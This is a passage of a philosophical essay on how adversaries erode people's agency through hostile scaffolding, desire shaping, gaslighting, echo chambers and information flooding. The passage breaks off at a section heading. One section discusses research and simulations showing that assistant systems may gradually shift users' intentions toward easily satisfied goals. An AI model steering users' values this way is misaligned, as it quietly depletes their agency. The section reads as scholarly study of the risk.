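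Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, give a more exact account. They define cognitive scaffolding as anything outside a person that changes how much thinking a task takes, or what kind. A month planner, for example, lets someone find two free weekdays in a row at a glance, which would be harder if they kept each appointment on a separate scrap of paper in a bag. Scaffolding is benign if it serves the user's interests, and hostile if it undermines them and serves another agent who helped put it in place. If a woman becomes so absorbed in a time-management tool that her work suffers and a competitor beats her, the tool is merely bad, unless the competitor recommended it in the hope that it would waste her time.

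Their main examples come from casinos, where a gambler repeatedly has to decide whether to keep playing. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that used a player's history to estimate how much they could lose before wanting to stop. Just before that "pain point", a "Luck Ambassador" would arrive with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos moved to subtler methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine. The casino makes the gambler's intention to play too stable by acting just before they would have reconsidered it, unlike Mara's manager, who makes her plans too unstable.

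Slot machines also distort this decision. On early mechanical machines, a player could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result, and the spinning reels are only an animation. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. The odds appear to be 1 in 20 × 20 × 20, or 1 in 8,000. But if the generator picks from 60 numbers for each reel, and only one stands for the jackpot, the true odds are 1 in 216,000. Timms and Spurrett call such scaffolding deep because much of the processing takes place in the equipment, whereas a misleading sign would be shallow.

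The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that hostile scaffolding is a serious problem. He argues that sharing a resource tends to keep it reliable, and that exploiting people through it is unlikely to be profitable. The first argument works for a town map, since thousands of people would notice a mistake. It is weaker for a gambling machine that adjusts to each player, or an AI assistant that writes each user a different schedule, because users cannot easily compare what they get. Gambling machines also bring in a growing share of casino revenue, which counts against his argument about profit.

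### Whether agency requires noticing attacks

An attack through a trusted tool is hard to notice. Swarup's worry about endless replanning leads him to the strong claim that agents who cannot detect attacks on their agency effectively have no agency.

Suppose Tom and Ann are both looking for work. An opponent Tom knows nothing about ruins every application he makes. He keeps devising new approaches that are sensible given what he knows, but none succeeds. Ann has no such opponent, and her plans work as often as most people's, but she couldn't detect an opponent like Tom's if she had one. Taken literally, Swarup's claim implies that neither of them has agency. This is plausible for Tom but not for Ann, who chooses her goals, makes plans and carries them out.

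Even in Tom's case, the failure to detect the attack is only part of the problem. If he found out about his opponent but couldn't get around him, his applications would still fail. Tom lacks the capacity to make plans that work, but he still has agency in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard, since he acts intentionally whenever he sends off an application.

Swarup could reply that a real capacity should hold up under pressure, and that Ann would be as helpless as Tom if somebody attacked her. That is a good reason to call her agency insecure. But almost anyone would miss a skilful enough attack, so hardly anyone would have agency if it required being able to detect attacks.

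Tom could also stop his endless replanning without detecting an opponent. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a note that an agent who realises she is wasting too much time deliberating should become less ready to reconsider. Tom likewise only has to notice that he fails far more often than he should. But how he explains the failures still affects what he does next. If he blames his own lack of talent, he may give up looking for work, but if he suspects an opponent, he can keep his next application secret.

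Looking out for attacks also takes time and attention, so people have to rely on quick signs, which will sometimes be wrong for the same reason that Cariani's low-effort triggers are. If Mara treats every late roster as sabotage, she will keep reworking her plans even in weeks when her manager has done nothing to disrupt them.

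## Arguments about shaped desires

People whose plans keep failing can notice the failures, but desire shaping (A3) leaves no such clue. If Mara's manager gets her to want the supervisor's badge, she makes a sound plan to get it, carries it out and is pleased with the result.

The attack is hard to define because every desire has outside causes. Mara may have first wanted to be a nurse because her aunt was one, and nobody would say that the aunt attacked her. Mara's contentment doesn't settle whether she was attacked, because she could be just as content with a desire her manager planted as with one she came to by herself. Critics and defenders of advertising face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to people assailed by demons, who gave them a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for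 orange squash. The philosopher Robert Arrington answered that advertising very seldom undermines anyone's autonomy. To decide between them, we need a way to tell a planted desire from any other desire with an outside cause.

Philosophers have looked for the difference in the person's present attitude to the desire, in its history, in the options she had when she formed it, and in the power other people hold over her.

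### Endorsing a desire

The best-known test comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt starts by distinguishing first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have a certain first-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

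Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he doesn't want to have. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", never considers which of his desires he should act on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the third takes the drug of his own free will and the first does not.

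Mara could be like any of them. If she spends her evenings collecting points in the staff app but wishes she didn't care about them, she is like the first addict, and her manager has got her to act on a desire she rejects. If she thinks it over and is glad to want the badge, the desire is her own by Frankfurt's test, whoever first put it in her head. And if she could drop that desire whenever she came to prefer nursing, and nothing stopped her from doing what she wanted, Frankfurt would say she had all the freedom anyone could wish for.

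An adversary can defeat this test by also getting the person to endorse the desire. The manager might tell Mara that wanting to lead a team is a sign of maturity, so that she wants the badge and is proud of wanting it. Watson raises this problem using the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like their place in society. The citizens may well want to want what the state has taught them to want.

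Asking whether Mara endorses her endorsement doesn't help, since her manager could have shaped that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the resulting regress, in which each level of reflection has to be endorsed at another level. Frankfurt thinks a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to a desire, which settles whether she endorses it. That does stop the regress, but a thorough manager would make Mara decisive as well. Frankfurt accepted that someone else may be responsible for a person's having a free will, as Cyr (2018) notes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*.

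The test can also give false positives. People disapprove of some traits and wishes that are plainly their own. Mara may be a little ashamed of how much a nurse's salary attracts her, but that doesn't mean anybody planted the attraction.

### The history of a desire

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented several cases to show that a person's present state of mind is not enough to determine whether their desires are their own. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) discusses one that closely resembles Mara's. Beth and Ann are equally talented philosophers, but Ann works tirelessly, while Beth has other interests and does only what she must. Their dean wants Beth to work more. He has psychologists identify the values that make Ann so industrious, and neuroscientists then implant those values in Beth and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now loves her work and, on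 reflection, fully supports her new way of life, so she passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Ann does.

De Marco and Cyr (2024) quote a darker version in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. A killer named Chuck has spent years training himself to be wholehearted about his cruelty. Psychologists replace the values of Sally, a gentle woman, with his while she sleeps. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill a neighbour, decides that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Sally and Chuck are much alike when they act, yet many people hold only Chuck responsible. If they are right, the difference in responsibility must come from how each acquired those values.

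Mele's explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess a value critically before adopting it. By that standard, Mara's manager has done much less, because Mara can discount his praise as flattery and ask whether the raise is worth having. The points and progress bars are closer to bypassing if she responds to them out of habit, without ever considering whether the points matter.

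Even then, bypassing doesn't always make much difference. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but has a few resistible urges a day. A manipulator flashes hidden messages that give him about one more urge a day, and he gives in to it about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating those snacks depends on where the urge came from. The app may likewise leave Mara responsible for each evening she spends on it, although the evenings add up. Philosophers have done little to connect wholesale reprogramming with everyday manipulation, so a verdict on Beth or Sally is only a rough guide to Mara.

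John Christman's 1991 test suits everyday cases better. On his account, a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have impaired her ability to reflect. Suppose Mara finds a message in which her manager tells head office that he will lend her the badge just before college applications close. If she would have resisted had she known this at the time, the desire fails the test. If she would not have resisted, because she already knew he wanted to keep her and she likes running a team, it passes. Her interest in nursing, which came from her aunt, also passes, because Mara would hardly have objected to learning where it came from.

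The condition about impaired reflection is the weak point. If the manager has spent a year teaching Mara to think well of him, that teaching may keep the message from bothering her. Gerald Dworkin similarly requires that critical reflection be free of manipulation and unacceptable social conditioning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* observes that such a theory has to specify which influences count as manipulation or unacceptable conditioning.

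### Upbringing

Parents shape desires more thoroughly than any manager does, and they start before the child can resist or reflect. Cyr uses this to defend Frankfurt. Nobody controls the character they start with. If people can't act freely from a character they didn't control, then no child's first choices are free, and it is hard to see how anyone ever becomes free.

Cyr argues that a person can act freely from values that someone else installed, and illustrates this with a story by Greg Egan. Brain damage leaves a man named Mark unable to feel pleasure, and doctors repair it with an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark can then adjust his own tastes, and he uses this ability to fall in love with a woman he meets. He worries that the choice wasn't really his, but later reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors had already shaped his mind, so 4,000 more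 people make little difference.

Defenders of historical accounts can reply that responsibility requires only that certain things have not happened to a person. Beth had settled values to erase and critical capacities to bypass, but a toddler has neither. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* proposes combining a historical test for adults with a non-historical account of toddlers. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers imaginary adults who have just come into existence and have never acted. If such people can be responsible for what they do, responsibility requires the absence of a bad history rather than a particular good one.

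This answer works for Beth and the toddler but is less clear for older children. A twelve-year-old in a closed sect can already reflect a little, and her parents may punish her for it, so her upbringing would probably fail Christman's test. That seems acceptable, since the objection was that ordinary upbringing would fail the test, and most parents don't raise their children like that.

Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters who changed the person. A freak natural event could give someone Sally's new values, and on a bypassing view that person would be no more responsible than Sally. Others hold that being subject to another person's will makes a difference. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* disputes that Sally is blameless, arguing that the change in her values may reduce her blame but does not remove it. For desire shaping, the natural case suggests that a historical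 test can reveal a loss of agency, but that we also need to know who caused the change, and why, to call it an attack.

### Sour grapes

Berlin's argument about the contented prisoner left open whether there is anything wrong with the new wish itself. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster argued that the answer depends on how the wish came about. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the term adaptive preference only for wishes that change this way, through a process that the person neither chooses nor notices and that spares her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. He contrasts this with character planning, in which she deliberately tries to change what she wants, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommend.

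Sour grapes and character planning can lead to the same wish, but Elster suggests ways to tell them apart. People with sour grapes tend to run down what they can't get, while those who plan their characters tend to learn to value the options they have. An adaptive preference also tends to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas a preference acquired through experience does not, because the person can't unlearn what she has found out.

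Suppose the manager has made Mara miss the exam three times. If she starts saying that nurses are badly treated and that she never wanted to be one, and begins to want the badge at about the same time, Elster would suspect sour grapes. Suppose instead that she decides nursing has to wait until her mother is well, and volunteers to train new staff because she expects to grow fond of leading people. She may want the badge just as much in this case, but she has chosen to want it.

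An adversary can therefore shape a desire without sending any message, by closing an option and letting the victim come to want it less. Mara would have no flattery to discount or campaign to discover. The method is unreliable, though, because people sometimes want a thing more once they can't have it, as Elster pointed out.

The obvious reply to Elster is that giving up on the impossible is often sensible. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum remarks that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish and are probably better off. Few of them do so deliberately, so by Elster's criteria their loss of interest would count as sour grapes. An unnoticed adjustment to a hard limit is evidently not a defect in itself. It matters more whether the limit is fixed, like gravity, or somebody is keeping it in place. Mara may be reasonable to stop longing for an exam she never gets to sit, since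 the longing only makes her miserable. But that doesn't excuse her manager, and it reduces her agency, because a person who no longer wants to be a nurse won't notice when it becomes possible again.

### Wants that prevent conflict

The political theorist Steven Lukes described cases where the people who keep a limit in place also gain from others' contentment with it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he distinguished three dimensions of power. In the first, one side wins an open dispute, as when the manager refuses Mara's request for study leave. In the second, the powerful prevent an issue from being raised, for instance by keeping study leave off staff meeting agendas. In the third, they shape what people want so that no dispute arises, as when the staff all want badges and nobody thinks of asking for study leave.

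Since there is no visible conflict, Lukes had to explain how anyone could know that power was at work. He proposed comparing what people want with what they would want if they could choose more independently, which he called their real interests. One of his examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did so only in 1962. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power kept people in Gary from raising the issue, so the company had little need to act.

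The comparison is good evidence that the company's power made a difference, but weaker evidence that it changed what anyone wanted. The people of Gary may have wanted clean air all along and kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, in which case the company restricted their options. Elster also objected that rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it, since people who can't change their situation sometimes resign themselves to it on their own.

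Critics also object that the idea of real interests lets outsiders overrule what people say they want. If Mara says she is happy with the badge, a follower of Lukes can reply that she would say otherwise if she were freer, and nothing she says will count against this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry about theories that say nobody can be autonomous while living under another's authority, even by choice. Such theories risk reserving autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of.

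Lukes answered in the book's second edition (2005) that he was claiming only that the powerful can mislead people, not that theorists have special access to the truth. The answer is fair as long as the claim remains open to evidence, as it was in the comparison of the two towns. Separating the diagnosis from the remedy also helps. Someone who concludes that the manager shaped Mara's desire doesn't have to take the badge away. They can tell her what he did, make sure she can sit the exam, and leave the decision to her.

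### When a system serves the intentions it shapes

Some AI researchers define a safe AI system as one that does what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is not enough, because a system's actions also affect what people later intend. A system that aims to satisfy its users can succeed by shifting them towards intentions that are easier to satisfy, even if it has no hostile purpose. People can't rely on noticing this, because they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

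Suppose Mara uses a careers assistant that learns from her approval. She approves when a suggestion works out, and suggestions about the warehouse work out more often than those about nursing school. The assistant therefore makes more warehouse suggestions, and she thinks about the warehouse more. A year later, the assistant is faithfully and honestly helping her get the badge.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations. In the simplest, a person chooses at random among four bets. One always pays 1, and the others pay 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time and 100 a hundredth of the time, so all four pay 1 on average. An AI that learned by watching still formed preferences among them, rating the third bet best 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%.

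In the next simulations, the value the person placed on each of four options drifted at random for 10,000 steps. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most and slightly raised that option's value. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet the person ended up choosing a single option. The person also earned more reward than before, so the AI did well by the standard of giving people what they want.

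Such a small nudge can matter because random influences mostly cancel out. If each one moves a value up or down by one unit, after 10,000 steps the value will typically be about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from where it started. A nudge of 0.005 units per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 50 units over the same 10,000 steps. But the simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, and its simulated person never gets bored, grows suspicious or asks a friend. It therefore shows what would happen if assistants steadily influenced people's values, and only experiments can show whether real assistants do.

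A defender of the usual definition could reply that people also intend to keep running their own lives, so a system that truly served their intentions would respect that too. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply but insist that agency should be a separate goal, because people will not rate a system lower for a loss they haven't noticed. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an "intention", but they are right that Mara's approval at the time is a poor measure of whether she is losing agency.

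Another possible remedy is for the system to serve people's original intentions. When Mitelut and colleagues gave the AI only the person's starting values, options still disappeared, though the loss was less severe. A real assistant built this way would also hold Mara to what she wanted at nineteen, even if she had since changed her mind for good reasons.

They also consider the reply that people have always given up some freedom for safety and company, and may reasonably give up more. They accept this but ask who is entitled to make that trade for everyone, and whether it could ever be safe to hand nearly all control to a technology that keeps advancing.

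Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring each action on how well it meets the person's intention and how it affects the goals that will remain open to her. Each goal that loses value adds a penalty, so a large gain in one goal can't make up for the loss of another. In a simulation with a fixed limit on how far the AI could lower an option's value, the options survived. But the proposal counts only goals that promote well-being, and somebody has to decide which those are. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A publicly agreed list is less arbitrary than one theorist's opinion, but it is still open to the charge that critics brought against Lukes.

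### Recognising the attack in time

Mara would want to know what her manager is doing before he succeeds. Frankfurt's test can help her only while her feelings are mixed, when she may notice that she is chasing a badge she would rather not want. Once the manager has changed her judgment too, she answers the test the same way as someone nobody has influenced.

Mara can ask herself Christman's question at any time, but her answer depends on what she knows. If the manager hides his purpose, a colleague who has seen his messages could recognise the attack months before she does. A sudden change is easier to notice. Sally was surprised by her new desire because she remembered what she used to be like, but a slow campaign may never surprise Mara in that way.

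Elster's best evidence is available only after the lost option returns, when an observer can see whether the person's preference reverses. Lukes also needs a comparison, either with similar people elsewhere or with the same people after the power over them has weakened. An observer can watch for a shrinking range of goals during the attack, as Mitelut and colleagues recommend, but will raise many false alarms, because anyone who marries, emigrates or finishes nursing school also rules out some other ways of living.

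Mara could write down in January what she wants and why. When she reads the note in June, she will see that her goal has changed and can ask what happened in between, though the note won't prove that anyone changed it deliberately.

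## Arguments about discouragement and corrupted belief formation

In June, Mara's note might show that she still wants what she wanted in January but no longer thinks she can get it. If her manager has only discouraged her (A4), a letter from the college with the real pass rate could correct her belief. The letter won't help if he has also corrupted how she forms beliefs (A5) by teaching her not to trust the college.

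Swarup blurs this difference a little by counting misinformation as an example of A5. If the manager lies to Mara once about the exam date, she can still correct the mistake by checking the college's website. In the clearest cases of A5, the adversary also makes mistakes harder to correct.

### Believing that something is impossible

Intending to do something takes more than wanting to do it. As the Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, few philosophers would say that people who think they have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery intend to win it, however much they want to. Philosophers disagree about what a person has to believe to intend something.

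On the strictest view, people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Paul Grice with observing that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. Bratman thinks this view is too strict. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* includes his example of an absent-minded man who intends to stop at the store on his way home but, knowing himself, doesn't believe that he will. Davidson's weaker view is that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. Bratman's own requirement is weaker still, since he holds only that such an intention would be irrational.

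The disagreement affects how convincing Mara's manager has to be. On the strictest view, he can end her intention to pass just by making her doubt that she will, while on the other views he has to persuade her that she can't. Even on those views, doubt disrupts her plans. If Mara gives herself one chance in ten, she can still sit the exam, but she can't base other plans on passing. She won't arrange childcare for the autumn, and she may skip revision whenever someone offers her overtime.

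If the manager convinces her completely, she stops planning for nursing school. She sees no point in looking up the application deadline or revising chemistry, because she thinks nothing she does will get her there. The college would have let her in, but she doesn't apply, just as Kathy doesn't try the door of the unlocked shed. This is also less work for the manager than blocking her plans, since he no longer has to find out when each exam is.

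### How a false belief can come true

If Mara doesn't apply because she thinks she will never be a nurse, she never becomes one, and her belief looks like good judgment. Her belief that she won't pass came true because she held it, but that doesn't mean she can't pass. She could have passed in January and may still be able to in December, though not if she forgets too much chemistry. She could find out by sitting the exam, but her belief keeps her from doing so. Psychologists have studied a related effect, learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after a period when nothing they did made a difference.

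A whole group can make such a belief come true. Suppose twenty workers at the warehouse each have an even chance of passing the exam, so about ten would pass if they all took it. The manager tells them that nobody from the warehouse ever passes, they believe him, and none of them applies. The next year he can say the same thing to the new workers, and anyone who checks the records will find that it's true but won't learn from them that nobody tried.

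### Honest bad news

A college tutor who tells Mara that she has no chance of passing may also make her give up. If the tutor is right, though, Mara saves a year and a course fee, and can plan something that will work. Without the bad news, she would be in much the same position as Tom, who kept sending new job applications that were bound to fail.

Swarup's definition of A4 doesn't require the discouraging belief to be false, and truth alone doesn't distinguish the tutor from the manager. The tutor could be honestly mistaken, in which case Mara misses a real chance although nobody attacked her. The manager could tell her she can't get in and be right by luck, because the college has cancelled the course. He would still be trying to hold her back, but she would lose nothing that was open to her. So the speaker's aim determines whether Mara was attacked, but she loses agency only if she could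 in fact have done what she was discouraged from doing.

Mara may not know either of these things, but she can look at the reasons she is given. If she is told "You got 38 in chemistry and you need 50", she can check the mark and use it to decide what to study. "People like you never pass" gives her nothing specific to improve. This is only a rough guide, because a careful manager could invent a chemistry mark.

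### Gaslighting

An adversary can corrupt how people form beliefs by making them doubt their own judgment so that they will rely on the adversary's. This is called gaslighting, after Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*. In the 1944 film version, Gregory has murdered Paula's aunt and married Paula to get at the jewels hidden in the aunt's house. When he lights the gas lamps in the attic to search for them, the lamps downstairs dim. Paula notices, and he tells her she is imagining it. He also moves things around the house so that she seems to have hidden or stolen them. She can't remember doing so, which seems to prove that her memory is failing.

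Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, considers a 2014 article by the philosopher Kate Abramson the most thorough analysis of the subject. On her account, gaslighters can't tolerate disagreement from certain people and try to leave them with no standpoint from which to disagree. They do this by demanding that the other person see things their way, backed by threats that are often unspoken. A gaslighter who says "That's crazy" is ordering the other person to drop the subject rather than offering evidence. In one of Abramson's examples, from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, Collier wants his fiancée Pat to give up golf and marry him. When Pat says she needs time to think it over, he tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper. Abramson thinks the risk of losing Collier gives Pat a motive to agree. Abramson (2024), in *On Gaslighting*, also distinguishes gaslighting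 from lying, since the gaslighter is trying to drive the other person crazy.

Spear agrees with much of this but thinks it leaves out the victim's reasoning. Collier can make Pat do as he says by threatening her, but he wants her to change her mind about herself, and she will do that only if she thinks he sees the situation better than she does. If she decides he is just being a bully, she may give in and still keep her own opinion. Gregory can do a great deal without threats because Paula trusts him and he gives her fabricated evidence.

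Spear contrasts the victim's position with an ordinary disagreement between equals. Two friends who get different totals for a restaurant bill can add it up again, but Paula and Gregory disagree about whether Paula's mind is working properly, and she has to use that same mind to check. Kirk-Giannini's *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* emphasizes the consequences of each answer. If Paula believes Gregory, her husband, she has to accept that something is badly wrong with how she forms beliefs, and if she doesn't, the marriage will probably not survive.

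Sometimes people should doubt themselves. If doctors diagnose early Alzheimer's disease, and friends can point to particular things a woman has forgotten, it would be arrogant of her to ignore them. Gregory imitates that situation. Spear proposes a rule that people should give up their general trust in their own judgment only because of evidence that it is unreliable, and never to keep the peace or save a relationship. His reason is that someone who can't trust her judgment can't trust it when it tells her that the relationship is worth saving, either. (Deferring to someone with better eyesight or better mathematics is fine, because she still trusts herself in general.)

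The rule would help Pat more than Paula, who has what looks like good evidence against herself. Spear adds Robert Pasnau's argument that self-trust is valuable in its own right, so Paula may reasonably keep her own view despite some contrary evidence. But a person who really has dementia could use the same argument to dismiss her doctors, unless someone can say how much contrary evidence is too much.

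An independent witness would help Paula more than either principle. In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) describes cutting the victim off from the wider community as an effective gaslighting strategy, and argues that third parties can help restore her standing in it. Suppose Mara's manager changes the roster after she has read it and insists that it always had her working on Thursday. A colleague's photograph of the old roster would settle the question without relying on her memory. But if Abramson is right about what makes people give in, the photograph may not be enough, because Mara also has to be able to risk a quarrel with her manager.

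### Echo chambers

An adversary can also attack people's trust in everyone else while leaving their trust in themselves intact. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes this from merely keeping people uninformed. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear certain voices, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics may learn a lot about new operas but miss the country's slide into fascism. The bubble bursts when she comes across the missing information. In an echo chamber, people may hear outside voices all the time, but they have already learned to distrust them.

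Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for doing so. His main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who regularly told his listeners that the mainstream media were corrupt. Several later studies found that Americans get news from across the political spectrum and concluded that fears about echo chambers were exaggerated. Nguyen replies that those studies are evidence only against bubbles, in which people don't hear outside views. He is right, but this means researchers looking for an echo chamber have to measure whom people trust, which is harder than recording which websites they visit.

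Endre Begby describes a technique that makes echo chambers especially hard to leave, which he calls evidential preemption. Mara's manager might use it like this:

1. He tells Mara that the college only wants her money and will write to say that she has an excellent chance.
2. The college sends an encouraging letter, because she does have a good chance.
3. Mara expected a letter like this from a dishonest college, so it doesn't persuade her that the college is honest.
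4. The manager's prediction has come true, so she trusts him more.

The third step is sound if Mara believes what the manager told her. An encouraging letter is then about equally likely whether or not the college is honest, so it doesn't help her decide which is true. The fourth step is weaker. An honest college would have sent the same letter, so the manager deserves credit only if he predicted something Mara had no other reason to expect. People easily overlook this, and skilful adversaries can give them better reasons to trust them by predicting details, such as the week the letter will come.

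Nguyen gives the example of Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A member of an online forum that promoted the theory went into the restaurant with a rifle, found no children and surrendered to the police. Other members decided that he was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

Distrusting most people is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around him were untrustworthy and hostile to the truth. His beliefs would have resembled those of someone in an echo chamber, except that they were accurate. An echo chamber also misdirects a trust that people can't do without. Everybody has to rely on others for most knowledge, since hardly anyone can check for themselves whether a surgeon is competent or the climate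 is changing.

### Flooding

In the third method, the adversary puts out so much conflicting or irrelevant material that finding the useful part takes too long. This doesn't require the victim to trust or distrust anyone in particular. Suppose the manager fills the nursing forum with posts by invented students, each describing a different set of exam topics. Mara needs five minutes to check whether a post is genuine. If one post in four is genuine, she spends about 20 minutes for each one she finds, but if only one in forty is, she spends more than three hours. It then makes sense for her to stop reading the forum, so she misses the genuine advice too.

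The manager doesn't need her to believe any of the posts, so they can contradict each other or even be true. Authoritarian governments have buried unwelcome news under distracting posts in this way.

Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl's *Flooding the Zone* used a simulation to test how flooding affects people who reason perfectly. Ten simulated people, each with four neighbours, tried to work out whether a claim was true. Ten pieces of useful evidence were initially scattered among them, along with up to 90 useless items. At each step, everyone picked one of their items at random and passed it to their neighbours. They revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and the useless items did not mislead them.

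Flooding still did harm, because the time it took for all the useful evidence to reach everyone grew in proportion to the number of useless items. With 90 useless items, only one item in ten was useful, and this had about the same effect as people keeping quiet nine times out of ten. Flooding slowed larger groups more. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the simulation after 50 steps, as an election date might end a real debate, flooding had made beliefs less accurate and driven them further apart.

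The simulated people chose what to pass on at random. Real people don't, and picking out the useful items would reduce the effect. But the simulated people could also take in any number of messages at once, which makes the simulation understate the effect. The simulation shows that flooding can work without fooling anyone, but the size of the effect in a real debate would depend on how people choose what to read and share.

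### When the victim reasons well

The simulated people made no mistakes in reasoning, and Paula arguably made none either, since her evidence did suggest that her memory was failing. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She looks for new sources, checks them against what she already knows and rejects the ones that seem unreliable. These are good habits, but they lead her further from the truth because what she "knows" came from the echo chamber. It seems odd to say that an adversary has damaged these people's ability to form beliefs if they are doing everything right.

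The same objection would apply to option restriction. A woman whose manager has blocked her from every other job still reasons well, but she has lost agency. There is no obvious reason to treat evidence differently from jobs. Whether a person can form true beliefs depends partly on her surroundings, just as a good map reader will get lost with a false map. Swarup makes a related point about agency in general, citing Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's early argument that agency has to be defined relative to an environment.

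On this view, the loss may begin in a person's surroundings, but it can come to affect how she thinks. One test is whether she would recover if she moved somewhere with honest and manageable information. Someone who had only been flooded with information would recover almost at once. Nguyen's teenager would not, because she would judge every new source by her old beliefs. A victim of gaslighting may go on doubting her memory in her next job, even though nobody there tampers with the roster. Each of them may have reasoned sensibly at every step and still ended up less able to learn the truth.

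Nguyen thinks the teenager could escape by suspending her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and starting again with some initial trust in everyone. He admits that this may be more than we can expect of people, who usually see no reason to try it. His real-life example is Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi, who became a young star of white nationalist radio. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained Black's trust. Black then spent years rebuilding his view of the world. A single case doesn't show how often this works, but this one fits the idea that the damage was to trust, since exposure to other opinions alone had not been enough.

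Some victims reason badly. The philosopher Quassim Cassam invented a 9/11 conspiracy theorist named Oliver and attributes his beliefs to gullibility, cynicism and prejudice. Nguyen accepts that people like Oliver exist, and that someone who joins an echo chamber for comfort is often to blame for it. Spear likewise thinks that victims of gaslighting share some responsibility for giving in if they had good enough reasons to resist and could recognise them, though this doesn't excuse the gaslighter. A test of reasoning might identify Oliver but would miss the teenager, so an investigator would also have to look at her sources to find out that something had happened to her.

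### Falsehoods that help

Some false beliefs make no difference to a person's agency, and some improve it by luck. If Mara thinks the exam is a week earlier than it is, she will probably be better prepared. Others help by encouraging people. Spear mentions athletes who perform better because they overrate their abilities, and patients who find an illness easier to bear because they expect to recover against the odds. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied that people are entitled to go beyond their evidence in some choices, such as whether to have a religious faith.

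Suppose Mara's aunt tells her that nine in ten applicants with her marks pass, when the true figure is one in three. The manager had convinced Mara that she had no chance, so she would not have applied otherwise. She revises hard and passes. She chose the goal, and she made and carried out a plan that worked, so it is hard to say that her aunt's lie reduced her agency, and it mostly undid the damage from the manager's lie.

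The aunt's lie still affected the rest of Mara's planning. Mara was so sure of passing that she gave up her job before the results came out, and if she had failed she would have had neither the job nor the college place. The truth would have served her better if it had been enough to get her to apply, since a one-in-three chance is worth taking if she keeps her job until she hears. The aunt would have done more harm if she had also told Mara to ignore the college's published pass rates. Mara might still have passed, but she would have had no way to check the next thing her aunt told her.

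## Whether manipulation removes agency or makes use of it

The lie Mara's aunt told about the pass rate worked only because Mara could weigh up the odds and plan accordingly, and her manager's lies depend on the same abilities. This is a difficulty for Swarup, who assumes that an adversary lowers Mara's agency by disrupting her planning, shaping her desires, discouraging her or corrupting her beliefs (A2 to A5). Many philosophers who write about manipulation think that a manipulator needs the target's agency to be working.

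Writers on manipulation mostly agree that it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. But they define it differently, and their definitions have different implications for the target's agency.

### Getting around reason

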